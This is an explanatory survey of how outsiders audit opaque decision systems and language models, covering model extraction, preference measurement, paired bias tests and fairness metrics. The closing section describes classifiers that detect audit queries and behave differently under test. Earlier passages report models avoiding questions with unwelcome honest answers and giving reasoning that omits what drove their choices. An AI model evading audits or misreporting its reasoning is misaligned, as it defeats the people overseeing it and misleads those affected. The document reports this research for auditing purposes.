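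In practice, lenders usually explain only rejections, and the suggested change may go well past the boundary, for instance because the applicant cannot change their age. A copy that treats these suggestions as ordinary approved applicants tends to put its boundary in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on a neural network trained on records from COMPAS, an American criminal risk score. With a query size of 100, it reached a fidelity of only 41.5%, worse than random guessing. Dissanayake and Dutta's method, which allows for suggestions lying close to the boundary, reached 76.5%. RECAST, which treats each suggestion as weak evidence about both classes, reached 85.5%. The advantage fades with enough ordinary answers, and a copy trained on labels alone then does just as well.

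Another kind of explanation shows how much each feature affected the score. The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that a linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so one query is enough to recover the model. The lender's logistic score requires one more step. At (0, 0) the score $p$ is 0.269 and the gradient is about (0.393, −0.197). Dividing the gradient by $p(1-p)$, or 0.197, gives the weights of 2 and −1, and the score itself then gives the intercept. This takes one query, whereas equation solving needed three. With 100 features it would still take one, instead of 101.

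Gradients also expose the creases in a ReLU network, where a neuron switches on or off. The gradient is constant on each flat piece between creases. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradients on either side of a crease differ by a positive or negative multiple of the switching neuron's weight vector. Milli and colleagues prove that such a network with $h$ hidden neurons can be reconstructed with on the order of $h\log h$ gradient queries, however many inputs it has. In their experiments on standard image datasets, using gradients cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude.

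### The Proofpoint scores

In the 2019 attack on Proofpoint's email filter, researchers trained a surrogate model on scores the filter left in message headers. The case became public as a numbered security flaw on March 30, 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to September 8, 2019.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) traces the leak of these headers to bounce messages. If a customer had not set the filter to check that recipients existed, the filter scored email sent to invalid addresses and passed it on to the customer's mail server. That server sent back a notice of failed delivery with the score in the headers. An attacker could therefore collect scores without an account with the customer or help from inside.

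Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected all versions of the product but disputed its importance. The copied engine, known as MLX, detects spam and plays no part in blocking viruses or malware. Its score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block anything. Most importantly, the "vast majority" of customers also ran a second engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. A copy trained on one batch of scores would not capture that. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", the same score as in MITRE's public record.

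Much of this is fair. The researchers had copied one component, and a copy can match a component closely without matching the whole system. But an attacker doesn't need to copy the whole system if the component has enough influence on the outcome, and the researchers' emails did get past the live filter. Customers who ran MLX alone had no second engine to fall back on. Proofpoint advised turning on the check for valid recipients and, optionally, removing the score from the headers, which it said would not make the filter less effective.

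### Many rules fit the same answers

A copy that agrees with the target on every tested input may still work differently, because any finite set of answers is consistent with many rules that differ only on untested inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a basic limit. With few queries, and explanations only for rejections, the data do not determine the decision boundary, so they aim to reproduce the target's behaviour and do not claim to have found its actual rule.

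More queries can narrow the possibilities if the outsider chooses them. Suppose one lender approves people with high incomes and another approves people with high savings, but in the available records the same people have both. The lenders would make identical decisions on those records, so an outsider who has only the records can't tell them apart, and may not even know that a lender looks at savings. An outsider who can submit an invented applicant with a high income and no savings can tell which rule a lender uses from a single query.

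Courts in several US states use COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret, so researchers have mostly had to work from a set of scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. These records leave out some of the questionnaire answers that go into the score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They looked at the lowest score given to defendants of each age. A criminal record should only raise a score, so the lowest scores should reflect little besides age. These scores followed a curve, although the company had described the effect of age as linear. After subtracting the curve, the researchers found that race did little to help predict the rest of the score. They concluded that COMPAS does not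 necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, contrary to ProPublica's analysis of racial bias, which had used the same records but different assumptions about age.

Rudin, Wang and Coker showed that a rule without race can account for the scores about as well as one with it. This undermines the claim that the data prove the scores depend on race, but it doesn't rule out that they do, because one of the missing questionnaire answers could be correlated with race and still affect the score. They also found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores. They suspected errors in the data, but an input they couldn't see might produce the same pattern.

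The evidence on age seems stronger than the evidence on race, since age was in the records and the curve was directly visible. Still, both questions are difficult mainly because outsiders could not submit test cases to COMPAS. With that access, a researcher could enter a made-up defendant at ages 20, 30, 40 and 50, keep every other answer the same, and compare the four scores to see the effect of age.

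## How can a language model's decision tendencies be measured?

An outsider can study a language model the way market researchers study people, by offering it many choices and working out which features of the options sway it. This is more practical than trying to solve for a formula, which works for a lender whose formula has a few weights on a few known features. A language model has billions of weights, takes free text as input and may answer differently each time, so it has no short rule to recover.

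Market researchers call this conjoint analysis. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) traces it to mathematical psychology and describes the standard version, in which people choose between products that differ on several attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate the attributes' effects because they set the attributes at random. Random assignment separates features that usually go together, such as a laptop's price and screen quality, just as inventing loan applicants lets a researcher vary income independently of savings.

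### From choices to weights

The usual model of choice gives each option a utility, $u$, a number for how strongly the chooser leans towards it. (For a language model, this implies nothing about whether it wants anything.) The probability of choosing option A over option B depends only on the gap between their utilities:

$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

If a model chooses A 73% of the time, then $u_A-u_B=\ln(0.73/0.27)$, which is about 1. A difference of 2 corresponds to choosing A 88% of the time, and a difference of 0 to choosing it 50% of the time.

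This formula is an assumption when applied to people, but Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that it holds exactly for a language model that answers with a single token, because the softmax is the same formula with logits in place of utilities. Log probabilities therefore give the lead directly. Without them, an outsider has to estimate the lead from repeated answers, and 73 choices of A in 100 tries would put it between about 0.55 and 1.44.

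The size of a lead also depends on the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles every lead, so someone who doesn't know the setting can't tell a strong preference from a low temperature. The ratio between two weights doesn't depend on the temperature. Suppose each extra dollar in price lowers the utility of a pair of headphones by 0.05 and a "best-seller" badge raises it by 0.6. The badge is then worth 0.6/0.05, or $12, and stays worth $12 if both weights double. This ratio is an exchange rate, the amount of one feature that makes up for a given amount of another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same property to compare how models value money, the environment and equality.

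### What sways a shopping agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to pick a good product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, assigned badges at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a weight to each feature for each of three models.

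They used the logarithm of the price, so their exchange rates come out as percentages. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight was 1.060 for an "Overall Pick" badge and −1.623 for log price. The badge therefore offsets a price increase by a factor of $e^{1.060/1.623}$, or 1.92, which means that a seller with the badge could charge 92% more without losing market share. The same calculation for other features gives these price increases:

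| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gain "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models favoured low prices and high ratings, as a sensible shopper would. They also accepted double the price for a product in the top row, which is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A "Sponsored" tag made all three slightly less likely to choose a product, reducing a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

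Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the position effect, which also persisted when they received a plain text list with no page layout. But the favoured position changed from the bottom row to the top row between the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release. An update may therefore invalidate an outsider's measurements without any visible change to the product.

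### Putting a price on a sentence

Counting how often a model chooses the product with a given feature doesn't reliably distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. A utility lead of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of selection and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%, so in a few hundred trials both look like 100%. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoid this problem by raising the favoured product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, mainly GPT-4o, using pairs of products matched on everything except one sentence.

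At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product nearly 100% of the time when it was accompanied by either a claim that it was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers or a neutral statement of fact. The neutral sentence stopped having this effect when the product was priced about 2% higher, while the best-seller claim was worth a premium of 12.9%. Across six sentences that each led GPT-4o to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, the premium ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

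One sentence can win more choices than another at equal prices yet be worth a smaller price premium. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices but was worth a premium of 1.6%. Saying that nine in ten buyers keep the product, when the rival's description said that one in ten return it, won 72% but was worth 22.3%. A logistic model with one fixed weight on price can't produce this reversal, because in such a model the sentence with the larger lead at equal prices can always offset a larger price increase. Fitted weights are useful summaries, but they can predict some choices badly.

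Comparing models is harder still, because the premium depends on how sensitive each one is to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing products with the best-seller claim at more than double the price. This mostly reflects low sensitivity to price rather than an extreme response to the claim, since even without the claim it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%.

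### Lives, risks and tasks

The most widely discussed exchange rates concern human lives and come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, using a bell curve instead of a logistic curve. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

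To compare lives, they described saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln(N)+b$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, $a$ is how strongly the model responds to that number, and $b$ is the country's baseline utility. A number of lives in one country matches a number in another when their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives matched one Japanese life.

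This sounds like a huge bias, but it has the same weakness as Nova Micro's premium. If two countries share the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A tenfold rate could come from a head start of 2.3 with $a=1$, or of 0.46 with $a=0.2$. On the logistic scale, a model with the first set of numbers would favour Japan in 91% of one-for-one choices, and a model with the second in only 61%. The exchange rate should therefore appear alongside the choice rate at equal numbers. (Differences in how systems treat individual people from different groups need their own tests.)

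Later studies cover newer models and more ordinary decisions. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All 12 were averse to risk, but their aversion varied nearly fourfold. The fitted values imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% about 67% of the time, while Ministral 3 (8B) would do so about 38% of the time. A customer who asks for investment advice without stating an attitude to risk gets advice based on the model's default attitude.

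In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the task they had chosen, so that the choice had a consequence. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 20 on a general index of capability. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so the models would choose an otherwise similar question over such a question about 86% of the time. This matters to anyone who relies on a model to decide which problems to report first, although a tendency in choosing between questions may not carry over to that job.

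### Asking the model instead

All of this takes thousands of queries. Asking the model how much weight it gives to price would take fewer, and Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested how accurate such answers are. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision with five attributes, and gave each character random weights for those attributes. One character choosing a flat might care a great deal about low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 example choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

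The researchers then estimated each model's weights by fitting a logistic regression to 5,000 new choices it made. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, without the training, gave reports that were almost unrelated to the trained models' estimated weights, so the trained models were not just guessing what a typical person would want.

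Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for decisions whose weights the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

An outsider usually can't retrain someone else's deployed system, so the relevant figures are probably 0.46 and 0.40. At those values, the reported weights account for only about a fifth of the variation in the measured ones. Self-reports are an easy way to choose which features to test, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

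A model's explanation of a particular choice can also leave out what influenced it. Plunkett and colleagues cite two studies, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), and conclude that written reasoning does not always reflect the factors guiding the answer. For example, a shopping agent could give a sensible comparison of prices and ratings even though a product's position in the top row influenced its choice. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does.

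### Does the preference belong to the model or to the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many measured preferences are products of the test. They gave five models survey questions from a global opinion dataset and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. This often shifted the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

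Khan and colleagues also re-examined the exchange rates for lives. When GPT-4o had to rate its preference between countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option for every pair. They conclude that forcing a model to choose can make it appear to hold values that it does not express when it can decline.

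This is a serious objection to saying that GPT-4o "values" Japanese lives ten times as much as American ones, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. A model with no leaning would choose at random or by position, and its choices would even out once the researchers swapped the order. The four-point scale still produced a ranking, so GPT-4o seems to have had some leaning that it didn't express when it could abstain. The more informative format depends on the use. A shopping agent has to buy something, so a forced choice is realistic, whereas a chatbot asked about the value of lives can decline to rank them.

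The simplest way to reduce the influence of format is to show every pair in both orders. Suppose investment X leads investment Y by 1.4 when X comes first and by 0.6 when it comes second. The average, 1.0, is the preference for X, and half the difference, 0.4, is the advantage of coming first. Buchanan and Foster use this correction, which they needed because most of their models strongly favoured one of two identical investments based on its position.

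Averaging over both orders can hide position bias, though. A model that always picks the first option ends up with a 50% share for each product, which looks like indifference. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences between professional tasks, but this trend largely disappeared when they excluded models with a strong position bias. It is better to report the results for each order as well as the average.

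Repeating each question reduces random error but doesn't show whether the result extends to other products. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of headphones, and their estimate for the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to over 26% depending on the pair. More repetitions with the same six pairs would not have narrowed that range.

Another check is to fit the utilities on some choices and use them to predict others. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, set aside 5% of their pairs for this purpose and also checked that saving more members of the same group received a higher utility than saving fewer. But if the held-out questions have the same wording and format as the rest, the predictions can be accurate just because a quirk of the format affects both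 sets.

In a stronger test of their method, Buchanan and Foster trained known preferences into a model and tried to recover them from new choices. When they set the risk-aversion weight to 0.0001 and 0.0045, they estimated it at 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. Both estimates are close, although the errors are larger than the paper's standard errors would suggest. The test shows that the method can find a preference that is there, but not that every preference it finds will hold when the wording changes.

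Researchers have to vary the wording of a request to see how much a measured tendency depends on it. Buecheler and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with four phrasings of the request. Stronger best-seller claims always beat weaker ones, but the premiums for strong claims moved by up to about 8 percentage points, and two of the strongest sentences swapped ranks under one phrasing. The format of the data mattered too. For Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, the best-seller claim was worth 2.0% when the product descriptions were given as text and 10.8% when they were given as a structured object. An outsider can reasonably trust large differences and rough rankings from experiments like these, but not exact percentages.

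Tendencies measured in one kind of behaviour may also not appear in another. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve the models' work and found no reliable effect. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) accept that black-box methods like theirs describe a model's observable behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

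Someone auditing a particular product can avoid part of this problem by testing the product itself. If a shop's assistant receives the catalogue as structured data and must recommend one item, the auditor should use the same format and task, vary the customer's wording, and repeat the test after each model update. The results will describe that assistant, even if the same model behaves differently elsewhere.

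## How can biases be found from outside, and can a system hide them?

A product's answers may depend on something that should not matter, such as an applicant's name. Auditors usually look for such a bias with a paired test. They send two inputs that differ in only one feature, compare the outcomes, and repeat this with many pairs.

### Estimating the gap

Economists have long run paired tests on human employers, answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés and counting how often each kind of name got a callback. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. For each of about 6,000 real US job postings, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model played a hiring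 manager who saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

Most pairs get the same answer twice, so the gap depends only on the pairs that don't. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and $n$ the total number of pairs, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

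For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443 in 24,024 pairs. The gap is therefore 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, with a standard error of 0.15 points and a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Gao and colleagues got the same interval with a resampling method that accounts for each job posting appearing in four pairs.

Before starting, an auditor has to decide how many cases to send. Suppose a system says yes to 50% of one group and 53% of another, and the auditor compares two separate sets of applicants instead of matched pairs. The auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group then needs about this many cases:

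$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.53\times0.47)}{(0.53-0.50)^2}\approx 4{,}350$$

Without matching, an auditor would need about 8,700 queries to detect a three-point gap, and about four times as many to detect a gap half as large. Matching reduces the number because differences between applicants no longer add noise. If the two answers differ in 15% of pairs, about 1,300 pairs, or 2,600 queries, are enough to detect the three-point gap.

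These figures assume independent cases, so sending one résumé 4,350 times would not be enough.

### Names on job applications

Here are the results for six of the 14 models. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Share of yes answers | Only White name got a yes | Only Black name got a yes | Gap in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
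| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Some of those nine could be false alarms, because 14 independent tests at the 5% level have about a 51% chance of producing at least one even if no model is biased. Seven of the nine remain significant after correcting for this. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points.

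Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between model generations, probably due to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. That seems plausible, but their panel includes only one model from 2023, so the older generation could have been more varied than it appears.

A name could still decide the outcome for an individual applicant even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in about 12% of pairs, but the differences went almost equally in both directions. Some of these differences may be random variation in the model's answers, which an auditor could measure by sending the same profile twice. The model answered yes for 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the profiles were similar, so something else may also have changed between the tests.

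The prompts in this audit were short, and much larger gaps can appear when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with altered names and an instruction not to discriminate. With these simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points.

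Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page might be causing the gap in interview rates, but deleting the phrases left the gap about the same. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The gap reached about 12 points when averaged over all four, and 15 with some individual versions. When gaps appeared, they consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

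An employer can't fully remove this bias by deleting names. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Reading the model's reasoning also failed to reveal the gap of 10 to 11 points that the paired test found. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

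Other hiring audits differ on the direction of the bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to Black male names. For India, it cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect. It also describes an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as demographic features. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job description. An employer should therefore test its own prompt with its own job descriptions, because the model could favor a different group there than in a published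 audit.

### Political slant

Researchers also use paired tests to look for political bias, asking a model to do the same task for opposing sides. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own models. They did so after President Trump ordered that chatbots from companies doing business with the government must be free of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

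OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five versions per topic ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

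OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased without exceeding the estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for a persuasive essay on each side of an issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

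The grader was a Claude model, so it could have favored Claude models. Anthropic checked this by using GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

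I think the grader matters less here than the setup.

Anthropic tested the Claude models with their usual system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. The comparison therefore doesn't separate differences between the models from the effects of their instructions, and Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, independent researchers Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with stricter criteria. They paired topics such as socialism and capitalism, and asked each model to argue for and against both. A grader looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side. On a scale where 100% means consistent treatment, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a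 long list of harms caused by Christianity, but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered narrower criticisms.

These scores don't refute Anthropic's, because the models and definitions of bias are different. A grader with a list of 38 techniques will find more asymmetries than one that checks for equal help. The pairs also match less closely than two copies of a résumé. Socialism and capitalism have different histories, so a fair answer about one doesn't have to mirror a fair answer about the other. Someone has to judge how much difference is reasonable.

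Another approach is to compare models with real political parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. Models tended towards centre-left and progressive positions and showed a negative bias towards right-conservative parties, even when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers.

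The size of the political slant is much less certain. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models a political questionnaire in 300 configurations. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected their positions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, varied only what the person asking said about their identity. They concluded from 30,990 responses by six leading models that standard audits partly measure how models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. An auditor should therefore repeat a political test while posing as several kinds of user.

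### Error rates by group

Paired tests show whether a feature changes a decision, but not whether the decision is correct. An auditor who knows the correct answers can compare error rates to see whether the system makes more mistakes for one group.

The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photo. They used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the services were right about 88% to 94% of the time. But for darker-skinned women, Microsoft's service was wrong 20.8% of the time, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. No service was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

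In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested updated versions of the systems and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's service, which was not in the first audit, was wrong for 31.4% of them. These results suggest that public criticism led the three companies to improve. But the second test used the same photos as the first, so it couldn't measure how much of the improvement extended to other faces.

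Error rates are harder to interpret when the predicted event is more common in one group than another. This problem was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score. In 2016, ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrest records for the two years after scoring. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

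Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that the score meant much the same thing for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were rearrested. This property is a form of calibration, in which people with the same rating have the same chance of the predicted event, whatever their group.

Both sets of figures are correct. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in the data were rearrested, and with different base rates like these, an imperfect score can't satisfy both standards. A simpler example shows why:

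| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The rating is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, yet people in group A who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk. To raise group B's rate to group A's 20%, the system would have to rate 12 more of group B's non-reoffenders as high risk. Only half of group B's high-risk people would then reoffend, so a high-risk rating would be less reliable for group B than for group A.

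Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives the general relationship:

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times s$$

Here $r$ is the group's base rate, $v$ is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and $s$ is the share of reoffenders rated high risk. If two groups have the same $v$ and $s$ but different $r$, their false positive rates must differ unless the predictions are perfect.

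The mathematics doesn't settle which standard a court should prefer. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs a rating to mean the same thing for everyone. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score can be calibrated to the arrest records and still overstate that group's risk.

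### Passing the test and acting otherwise

The methods described so far assume that the auditor receives the same answers as everyone else. A provider that wants to look fair may try to give auditors different answers, or may offer a misleading account of how its system works. Researchers call such practices fairwashing. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues started with an unfair model and searched for short lists of rules that closely imitated its decisions but scored better on fairness. A company could publish such a list to explain decisions it had made in another way.

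A provider can also answer auditors with a fairer model than the one its customers get. To do this, it must recognise the auditor's queries, which is fairly easy with a standard paired test because the auditor may send thousands of near-duplicates from one account within a few hours. The names in the queries can be another clue, since Gao and colleagues took theirs from lists in well-known papers.

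*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a biased classifier can detect when it is being tested. LIME and SHAP are tools that explain a decision by sending the model many altered copies of an input. The researchers built a classifier that recognised the altered copies. It judged real defendants by race alone but judged the copies by a harmless feature, so LIME's explanations pointed to that feature.

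An auditor can make an audit harder to detect by spreading queries over many accounts and days, making up new names, and copying the style of real applications. This may break the provider's terms of service, and it doesn't guarantee that the audit will go unnoticed. Some researchers are therefore looking for audits whose results hold even if the provider tries to cheat.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, define one such guarantee. They measure fairness by demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates, and write it as $\mu(h)$ for a decision rule $h$. The auditor knows which family of rules the system uses but not which rule. After sending a set of queries $S$ and reporting an estimate $\hat\mu$, the auditor considers every rule in the family that would have given the same answers. The audit is manipulation-proof to within $\epsilon$ if

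$$\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)}|\mu(h)-\hat\mu|\le\epsilon$$

where $h^*$ is the system's actual rule and $\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)$ is the set of rules that agree with it on $S$. The provider can then switch to any rule in this set without making the estimate wrong by more than $\epsilon$.

Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income. Incomes in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those in group B from 0 to 2. If the cut-off is 0.7, the lender approves 30% of group A and 65% of group B, a gap of 35 percentage points. Ten well-chosen queries locate the cut-off to within a thousandth, which leaves the gap uncertain by about 0.05 points. The lender can't change the gap by more than this without contradicting an answer it has already given.

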